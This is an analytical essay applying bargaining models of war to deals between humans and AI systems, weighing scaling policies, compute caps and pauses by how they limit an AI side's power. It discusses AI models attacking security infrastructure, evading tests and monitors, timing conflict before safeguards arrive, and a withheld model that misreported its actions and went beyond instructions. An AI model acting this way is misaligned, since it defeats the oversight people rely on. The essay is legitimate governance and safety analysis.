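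AI development may contain similar thresholds. For example, gaining the ability to run copies of itself on computers outside its developer's control might change a system's chances in a conflict much more than a long series of ordinary improvements. A concession may also be hard to divide, as when a developer decides whether to give a system unsupervised internet access. Fearon finds that indivisible concessions can cause war even when each one is small, because each causes its own jump in power.

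In Fearon's model, a jump of any size can lead to war if the parties are patient enough, which would be discouraging because some small jumps seem inevitable. Powell attributes this result to Fearon's treatment of the damage from war as a one-time loss, which becomes negligible next to an endless future as δ approaches 1. Powell shows that if fighting instead destroys a fixed share d of everything at stake in every period, the jump has to be at least d/(1 − d) to ensure war. With d = 0.2 this threshold is again 0.25, and for a system that humans can shut down with little loss it is again close to zero.

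The correction holds only when the weakening side makes the offers. That side then keeps whatever is saved by avoiding war, which gives it some margin against a jump. If the dissatisfied side also makes the offers, it can push the other down to what it would get by fighting. Powell finds in an appendix that any jump can then lead to war between sufficiently patient parties, even when war destroys a fixed share. At present, humans mostly set the terms for AI systems. If more powerful systems set them instead, the same small jump would become more dangerous.

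### What to ask of each instrument

Scaling policies, compute caps and pauses differ in which of these quantities they control. In the worked example, a rule that lets p rise by 0.1 at a time controls only step size, and the deal fails if developers take a step every year. It still fails if the rule adds a two-year wait between steps, which spreads the total rise of 0.5 over ten years. With a three-year wait the deal passes, and it would still pass if p kept rising at that pace until it reached 1. But humans could then keep at most 0.2 of the stake, the part that a fight would have destroyed. With a ceiling of 0.35 on p, they could keep up to 0.72.

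## Scaling policies with capability thresholds

Several AI developers have written capability-gated scaling policies, which require specified safeguards once a model passes a set capability threshold. The earliest policies also scheduled tests by the amount of training compute, which comes close to a limit on step size. Anthropic has since dropped that schedule, and neither it nor OpenAI sets a minimum time between steps. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a ceiling on capability but gave no number.

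### The early step rules

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, required the company to retest its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It also required tests every three months to catch improvements made after the main training run. A revision in October 2024 kept the fourfold step and lengthened the interval to six months, according to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, also from 2023, called for tests at least every twofold rise, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold rise.

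Anthropic added a safety margin. Its tests were meant to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. A model that had just passed could therefore go through the full fourfold increase in effective compute before the next test and still be short of that level by a factor of 1.5.

How often the steps come depends on how fast effective compute grows. To illustrate ordinary progress, Anthropic's current policy uses a year in which computation and algorithmic efficiency each rise threefold, a ninefold rise in all. Progress at double that rate would mean an 81-fold rise in a year. The three rules would have produced these numbers of steps:

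| Step rule | Steps a year at ninefold growth | Steps a year at 81-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Every twofold rise (OpenAI) | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Every fourfold rise (Anthropic) | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Every sixfold rise (Google DeepMind) | 1.2 | 2.5 |

When progress is twice as fast, developers run twice as many tests, but they can continue scaling as soon as a model passes. The AI side's chance of winning a conflict, p, could therefore rise as fast as money and chips allow.

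The rules also assumed that little of importance happens within one step. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, questions this for the larger steps. In earlier experiments, in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold rise in computation. The commentary concludes that a model's risks could change over a threefold rise or less, which is a reason to prefer OpenAI's smaller step. That seems right, though a jump could also occur within a twofold rise.

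The sixfold margin was the first part of the policy that Anthropic changed. In its review of the policy's first year, the company admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the margin, and that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model.

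### One round of Anthropic's current policy

Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, relies mainly on a schedule. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis between reports when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it determines that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

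Each report covers at least four threats. The first is that AI systems could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and the second is that they could replace the scarce experts who could develop new ones. The third is sabotage by misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and the fourth is the automation of research.

The sabotage threshold comes closest to describing p. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". A model could cross it without becoming more capable if the company gave it more access. Anthropic expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and tamper with the evidence about their safety. The weapons thresholds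 are much less directly relevant to p, since they mainly concern what people could do with a model.

Anthropic's staff weigh the evidence to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the company says it cannot yet specify decisive tests in advance. It has two lists of measures for models that cross one. The first contains the company's own plans, such as filters against weapons-related requests and controls against theft of the model. The second contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry. For sabotage, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its systems will not irreversibly raise the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

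The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development goes ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models create the same risks anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust. Outside review is mandatory only if the trust asks for it, or if a report on a model that has crossed the research threshold leaves out information that a reader would need to judge it.

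*All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, says that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a committee of the board. It also quotes Google DeepMind's rule that when a model reaches an "alert threshold", corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan. In both procedures, the developer makes the final decision.

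### The pledge to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3.0 dropped that general pledge in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't.

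Anthropic describes the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. The first applies when Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay as needed until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second applies when Anthropic has strong evidence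 that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers a model that crosses only the weapons or sabotage thresholds.

Anthropic has since said explicitly that it may pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so. Holden Karnofsky pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A critic in the comments on the LessWrong copy replied that the old text clearly read as an unconditional policy, which makes the move to a conditional one "massive". Whatever one thinks of Anthropic's reasons, the critic seems right about the size of the change, because Anthropic's commitment to stop now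 depends on its competitors, even though it still commits to test.

Whether the change matters for a deal depends on the parties. If the AI side consists of all advanced systems, a pause by one company may barely slow the rise in p, so Anthropic's reasoning also applies to bargaining. In a deal between a company and its own model, however, the power of that model's successor matters most, and the company could limit that power alone.

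### Safeguards that lower p without lowering capability

Under these policies, a developer must work on safeguards when a model crosses a capability threshold. Once the developer judges the safeguards adequate, it continues training and releasing models, and capability keeps growing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that tests AI models, found that three developers' policies each called for a halt when safeguards were insufficient for the risk. The same level of capability can therefore require a halt at one company but not at another with better safeguards.

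OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the same structure, with two capability levels in each of three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with a "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with a "Critical" capability, which could open new routes, also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI called the framework the foundation of its approach in a May 2026 announcement about its legal compliance, and was still applying both levels that September.

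Some of the abilities that would matter most in a conflict between a model and its developer fall outside these categories. OpenAI lists long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, self-replication and undermining safeguards as research topics, and is still developing tests for them. In 2024, Anthropic similarly replaced its threshold for self-replication with a checkpoint that prompts further evaluation, because it had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not require stronger safeguards.

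A policy of this kind limits power only if its safeguards make the AI side less likely to win at a given level of capability. Suppose that u is the AI side's chance of winning with no safeguards in its way, and r is the chance that the safeguards fail. If safeguards either fail completely or stop the attempt, then

p = ur.

In an invented example, a model has u = 0.2 and safeguards that fail half the time (r = 0.5), so p = 0.1. Its successor has u = 0.5, which raises p to 0.25 if the safeguards stay the same. If conflict would destroy 5% of what is at stake, the largest tolerable shift for patient parties is about 0.05, so r has to fall to about 0.3 for a deal to survive the new model. If conflict would destroy only 1%, r has to fall to about 0.22. For a deal, "adequate safeguards" could therefore mean safeguards that improve fast enough to offset most of the gain in capability.

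Safeguards can also fail later. In the example, the successor with r = 0.2 has the same p as the old model, 0.1. If it finds a way around every safeguard, p rises to 0.5 without further training. A cap on capability would reduce how much power the model could gain from such a failure.

Isolation and automatic stops also make the model easier to shut down, so d may fall along with p. Humans would then be safer but have less reason to keep their promises to the model.

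The timing of safeguards also matters. If a developer adds them only after training, p rises and then falls, and the AI side becomes the weakening side. A model that expected new safeguards to cut its chances from 0.25 to 0.1 would have a motive to act before they arrived, again assuming that conflict would destroy 5% of the stake. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of Critical models, which would reduce that motive, although its stated reason is the risk of harm during development.

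### The release of Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the reasons for this conclusion and the plan for release.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw unknown to the software's makers. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a model reaches the High level, which is lower, if it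 can develop working zero-day exploits that operate remotely against well-defended systems, or if it can meaningfully help with stealthy intrusions that have real-world effects.

The evidence for Astra included a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed ones. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In work led by experts, Astra broke out of a protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. On a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

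OpenAI had to address two dangers, that people would misuse Astra and that Astra would take unauthorized actions. To prevent misuse, it trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. In a test made up of attempts to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's advanced cyber abilities would go first to a small group of testers and then to participants in a programme for defensive security work, but not to ordinary users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work.

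These restrictions do little to reduce p, because they limit what customers can ask for, and a misaligned model would not need a customer's request to act against its developer. They could still matter if the model needed human accomplices, or if its plan depended on running in many customers' systems with its full cyber abilities.

Safeguards against unauthorized actions are more relevant. OpenAI tested whether models facing very difficult tasks would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. Its agents had done this in July, when they compromised another company's systems during an evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is evidence about what Astra tends to do, not what it could achieve in a conflict. No deal is necessary if Astra is well aligned, but if it is misaligned and behaved well because it recognised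 the test, the result is little evidence about p.

Monitoring and isolation affect p directly. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's classifiers inspect the model's internal activity and pass concerns to automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In slower cases, about an hour could pass before anyone intervenes. That may be fast enough to stop a long campaign of sabotage, but it seems too slow for a model that can break into another system in minutes.

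For this capability, u and r probably rise together. Isolation depends on software without exploitable flaws, and Astra is unusually good at finding such flaws. OpenAI uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in its own systems, and it expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. r would then depend partly on whether AI systems cooperate with each other against humans, which is one of the things humans would hope to learn through a deal.

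Astra reached the Critical level about seven months after OpenAI first treated one of its models as High in cybersecurity, and the framework required no minimum interval between the two levels. Since Critical is the highest level, a much stronger successor would have no further cyber threshold to cross and would need only what Astra already needs, adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and held back a large training run until it had stronger protections, so the policy slowed the model. The policy then allowed the same capabilities to go ahead with those protections in place.

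Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to press reports quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go beyond its instructions. The decision had nothing to do with a capability threshold. OpenAI hoped to train further models from the same base.

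### Thresholds for AI-run research

Both companies treat AI systems that speed up AI research as a separate danger, and some of their thresholds refer to the speed of progress. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that automation likely helped cause.

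For the second case, Anthropic has to observe or expect "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The rate must be double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Doubling means making two years of baseline progress in one year, so a baseline ninefold yearly rise becomes an 81-fold rise. It must also be plausible that automated research causes much of the doubling, and that progress would become even faster if the trend continued.

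The company has had trouble settling on this wording. In March 2025, it set one threshold for automating entry-level research and another for dramatic acceleration. By February 2026, it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. Version 3.0 then referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in capabilities, since doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress. In July, it added that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if AI tools are making that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be.

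This threshold is the closest thing in Anthropic's policy to a limit on pace. For a deal, total progress is a better measure than productivity, because p depends on what systems can do. The requirement about what causes the progress makes less sense for bargaining. If progress doubled because developers bought twice as many chips, the threshold would not apply, although power could shift just as fast.

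Doubling the pace of progress is also a late trigger. In the earlier example, a deal could hold if p rose from 0.1 to 0.6 over eleven years, but not over ten. If p rises in line with capability, a 10% increase in pace is enough to break that deal, while even a 90% increase would not reach Anthropic's threshold.

For this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, run ambitious security projects, examine its models for misalignment and submit its findings to an outside expert. Crossing the threshold does not by itself require the company to slow progress down again. Since the threshold also defines "highly capable" models, the two conditional commitments to delay apply once it is crossed. A delay would slow growth, but it would end once Anthropic could show that the risk was under control or believed that it had lost its lead, even if progress had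 not returned to its earlier rate.

OpenAI's 2025 framework also uses speed as a threshold. One of the tests for Critical self-improvement is whether a model produces a generational improvement in about a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and does so for several months. OpenAI later wrote that developers should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. That condition would permit very rapid growth once OpenAI considered it met.

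### Safety cases and the proposal for a ceiling

In August 2026, OpenAI cited the need for stronger safeguards as its reason for slowing its own training, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A month later, it proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes such a safety case as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

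OpenAI's training guidelines cover alignment training, isolation and monitoring. Another member of staff writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the case, and the training team has to respond. Bu Shuqing's (卜淑情) *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that senior leaders then review the case and that each can veto the run. If staff fail to answer a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

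Safety cases would put the decision to stop closer to the moment when p changes. A rule that applies only before release lets a developer train a much more powerful model and keep it running internally. These guidelines apply to every frontier reinforcement learning run, whether or not the model has reached a threshold. They might also limit step size indirectly, since it should be harder to argue that a model is safe when it is very different from its predecessor. But a developer with a persuasive argument could still take a very large step, and the guidelines wouldn't require it to wait before taking another.

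OpenAI came closer to proposing a capability ceiling on 30 November, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards at successive capability thresholds, the first of which should concern how well humans can monitor a model. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal builds on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which asked developers to agree on common measures of progress and on the monitoring improvements needed at each threshold.

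OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. How well any such measure tracks power is a separate problem. A limit set relative to human abilities is at least closer to p than an absolute score is, because p depends on the strength of both humans and AI systems.

However, the limits would rise as confidence in safety grows and as people become more capable. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that he expects monitoring and alignment to constrain progress in the near term, and society to decide later how much smarter than people AI should become. If human power grows as fast as AI power, raising the limit need not change p. If developers raise it only because their safeguards have improved, the deal depends on r again. Because the parties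 expect the limit to move, a deal could fail today over a limit that OpenAI has not yet set.

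## Caps on computing power and on AI-run research

A compute cap limits the computation that goes into an AI system. Developers can estimate this before they start training, but they can't test a model's capability until it exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, have drafted a treaty in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to cap training. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they write that they would rather limit capability itself, but that nobody can confidently predict what a new system will be able to do.

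Caps on computing power are usually expressed in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. A cap on training limits the total number of FLOP, and a cap on running a model limits FLOP per second.

### What a cap counts and who checks it

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires advance approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs need no approval. By August 2025, 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model then near the state of the art, which took about 3 × 10^24. Many of these models are free to download, so the draft also limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. Developers could not lower the count by using less precise arithmetic, because the draft counts either the actual operations or their equivalent at a standard precision, whichever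 is higher.

Each government would report training runs above 10^22 FLOP to a technical body before the runs begin, and give it the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The code could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could order a halt if the model showed worrying abilities.

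To prevent secret runs, the draft requires any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen chips could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Governments would have 120 days to find and register larger clusters, using sales records, power consumption, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. By their figures, a hidden cluster of just under 100 chips could reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP in about four months, so the cap is weakest against small clusters that run for months.

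At declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun declared jobs to check that the results match. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could let a company keep serving customers while preventing it from training.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, proposes much higher limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025). He would cap the total computation that goes into any output of an AI system at 10^27 FLOP, and a system's running speed at 10^20 FLOP per second. Companies would report anything above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second, at first through quarterly estimates and eventually with cryptographic proof. Part of the enforcement would be built into the chips, which might, for example, connect only to approved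 chips or stop working unless a supervising authority regularly renewed their permission.

Aguirre also uses a broader total, which includes every computation that could have affected the output, such as preparing data, fine-tuning, or running a larger model to produce training examples. The total for a small model that learns from a large one therefore includes the large one's total. It leaves out earlier computation only where a person has since made a significant change to the material. Taken literally, this rule would also limit long-running AI agents. A system that kept building on its own outputs at the maximum speed, without significant human input, would reach the 10^27 FLOP limit in under four months.

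### Rules for how companies divide their computing power

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes restricting how companies use their computing power without capping the total. Its main proposal, in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on the group's scenarios, mentions a simpler version in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, with 80% for customers and 20% for all research.

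Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check the shares. Because they would have trouble telling safety research from capability research, the AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety allocation to improve its models would then pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. The group suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5%, to find out how much companies can publish without making the research less useful. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data, because they could otherwise do much of their research through their customers.

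The government would adjust the minimums according to how fast capability was growing. The group suggests measuring this with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a common scale even if they took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They estimate a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, along with a slope α that reflects how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. The predicted score is

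score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The researchers fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

If the index rose too fast, a regulator could raise the customer minimum from 70% to 75%, leaving nothing for capability research. Some progress would continue even then. In its modelling, the AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research improves capabilities as much as allocating another 5% to capability research would.

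The adjustment is essential because a fixed percentage of a growing stock also grows. If a company's computing power tripled every year, the 5% left for capability research would equal the company's entire original stock after about 2.7 years.

### Slowing the feedback loop

When AI systems run AI research, each gain can speed up the next, which could turn steady growth into a jump. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies wait some time, perhaps nine months, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. The table compares this rule with immediate use in an invented example, where a new model takes eight months of research at human speed and each new model doubles the speed of research once the company can use it.

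| Model | Month finished with immediate use | Month finished under the nine-month rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 |
| 3 | 14 | 20.5 |
| 4 | 15 | 24.5 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 26.8 |

With immediate use, the company finishes four models between months 12 and 15.5. If each one raised p, the total rise could exceed the largest tolerable shift before anyone had time to renegotiate. This example ignores the limits on chips and training time that real projects would face. The nine-month rule spreads the same models over a longer period, although the gaps between them still shrink. Fixing the capability of the models that companies may use for research would do more to stop the acceleration. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be feasible within a single country only if the fixed level were fairly high.

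The nine-month rule has other advantages for the group. It delays the point at which a model could sabotage research or give its successor its own goals. It has the largest effect if AI-run research turns out to be very fast, so people who doubt that it will be fast should have less reason to object. However, auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, and exceptions for safety work or testing would make it easier for companies to cheat.

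In the group's modelling, the rule allows faster progress than the compute minimums do at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. That seems better for a deal, because a few months' delay protects very little in the early stages, while later a single new model could change p a lot. The group itself considers it a weakness of fixed compute shares that most of the time they gain comes early.

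The MIRI draft deals with the feedback loop by trying to stop development before any system can automate AI research. If such a system already existed, it could look for more efficient training methods while running on permitted chips. Governments would then have to monitor what existing models do, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting whether someone is training a new one.

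The proposals therefore control different parts of a power shift:

| Proposal | Main limit | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP for a training run | Ceiling on training computation |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model | Step size |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP in total and 10^20 FLOP per second | Ceilings on total computation and running speed |
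| AI Futures Project | At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research | Pace |
| AI Futures Project | Nine-month wait before using a model for AI research | Pace of AI-assisted progress |

Developers could approach Aguirre's ceilings as fast as they liked. The MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to each run, so several runs could add up to a large change unless the inspectors who must approve each run considered the earlier ones. The AI Futures Project's rules slow growth but set no final limit, so they cannot alone protect a deal between very patient parties.

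### How efficiency gains leak through a cap

All the ceilings in the table limit computation, and the same computation buys more capability every year. Effective compute therefore keeps growing while actual computation stays fixed. If efficiency improves by a factor of r a year, effective compute rises fourfold every

12 × ln 4 / ln r months.

Anthropic's first policy required new tests at each fourfold increase in effective compute. Aguirre's cap is 1,000 times the MIRI cap, so the third column shows how long it would take for training with 10^24 FLOP to achieve what 10^27 FLOP achieves today.

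| Efficiency gain per year | Time for a fourfold rise | Time for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 15 months | 6.3 years |
| 6x | 9 months | 3.9 years |
| 16x | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 60x | 4 months | 1.7 years |

The best-known estimate, about 3x, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It uses data from 2012 to 2023 and covers pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. The researchers also looked for a speed-up by comparing progress before and after various years. Progress was usually only slightly faster afterwards, and the difference was clear only for 2017, but they had too little data to rule out a modest acceleration. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 review, lists other estimates of about 3x to 4x.

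More recent work suggests higher rates. Using their common scale, Ho and colleagues estimated efficiency gains that were higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the computation needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. The 6x row uses an illustrative value from that range. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

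The two highest rates come from MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes training done after the first stage. It measures how much less computation later models need to match a capability others already reached. This may overstate how much progress would continue under a cap. Developers may have prepared newer models more thoroughly for the benchmarks, and many of these models use more computation when they answer. Some also learn from the outputs of larger models, a source of progress that would run out if nobody could train larger ones. I would treat 60x as a warning about how high the rate could be, and 3x as a cautious estimate that may be out of date.

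This difference can decide whether a deal holds. Suppose that each fourfold rise in effective compute adds 0.1 to p, starting from 0.1, and that d = 0.2 and δ = 0.95 as in the earlier examples. Three rises take p to 0.4. By Krainin's condition for long-term shifts, a deal can survive that increase if it is spread over at least 2.6 years. At 3x a year, the increase takes 3.8 years and the deal holds, but at 6x it takes only 2.3 years and the deal fails. If both sides expect a fourth rise, the deal fails even at 3x. Unless something also stops the efficiency gains, a cap on computation therefore limits only how fast effective compute grows, and nobody knows that rate very well.

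### Running more copies for longer

A training cap also doesn't limit the computation used to run models after training. A company that doubles its chips can run about twice as many copies of the same model, or let each copy work longer on a problem. Either could raise p without a new training run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, citing OpenAI's o-series models, which improve their answers by using more computation when they run. Their draft would let the coalition's governing council limit the annual production of AI chips, mainly to keep any country from quickly building superintelligence after leaving the agreement. Limiting chip production would also limit the number of copies.

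Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP per second, which he roughly equates to 100,000 H100 chips, directly restricts how fast an AI system can run. Under his definition, copies that exchanged outputs would share one limit, because each one's computation would affect what the others produced. Copies that did not exchange outputs would each have their own limit, even if they had the same goals.

The AI Futures Project's proposed customer minimum could increase the number of copies at work. It would move computing power from research to customers, which would slow the arrival of a stronger successor but may give the current model access to many more people and computer systems. Whether p falls in the short run depends on which effect is larger. A deal with the current model might be harder to keep in the months after the rule takes effect, although the long-term shift in power would be slower.

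### If a cap slows capability only a little

Critics can reasonably object that a compute cap would look like a halt while capability kept growing. In Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, computation and efficiency each triple every year, so a fourfold combined gain takes about 8 months. Freezing computation would lengthen that to about 15 months. If efficiency rose 16x a year instead, the freeze would lengthen the time only from about 4 months to 6. A freeze would also slow efficiency gains if researchers need large experiments to find better methods, but a cap on individual runs would still permit many small experiments.

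Aguirre accepts much of this objection. He cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and concedes that a cap would soon stop being useful if the most capable systems followed the same trend. *Keep the Future Human* therefore allows an international agency to lower the limits as algorithms improve. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would endanger security. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto.

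Lowering the thresholds becomes harder each time. To offset gains of 3x a year, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 H100 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. If the gains were 16x a year, the limit would fall to a single chip after one year. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

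They therefore want to stop the efficiency gains. Their draft restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it did not advance general abilities. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They think governments could do this because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research.

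The approved list of training methods covers algorithms as well as ways of selecting and generating data. This could matter because Epoch AI suspects that better data, rather than new algorithms, accounts for most of the efficiency gains. If inspectors found an unapproved method in a medium-sized run, they would also have evidence of forbidden research.

A single discovery could still undo years of restraint. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress at the average rate. A similar discovery under a cap would raise effective compute by about 1.4 fourfold steps at once, possibly with little warning. Restricting research makes such discoveries less likely, but one made in secret could leave the two sides with very different estimates of p.

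## Pauses and what happens when they end

A pause stops some of the activities that make AI systems more powerful while others continue. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued. The AI side's chance of winning a conflict, p, can therefore still rise during a pause, and how far it can rise depends on what the pause covers.

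| What stops | What can still raise p | Example |
|---|---|---|
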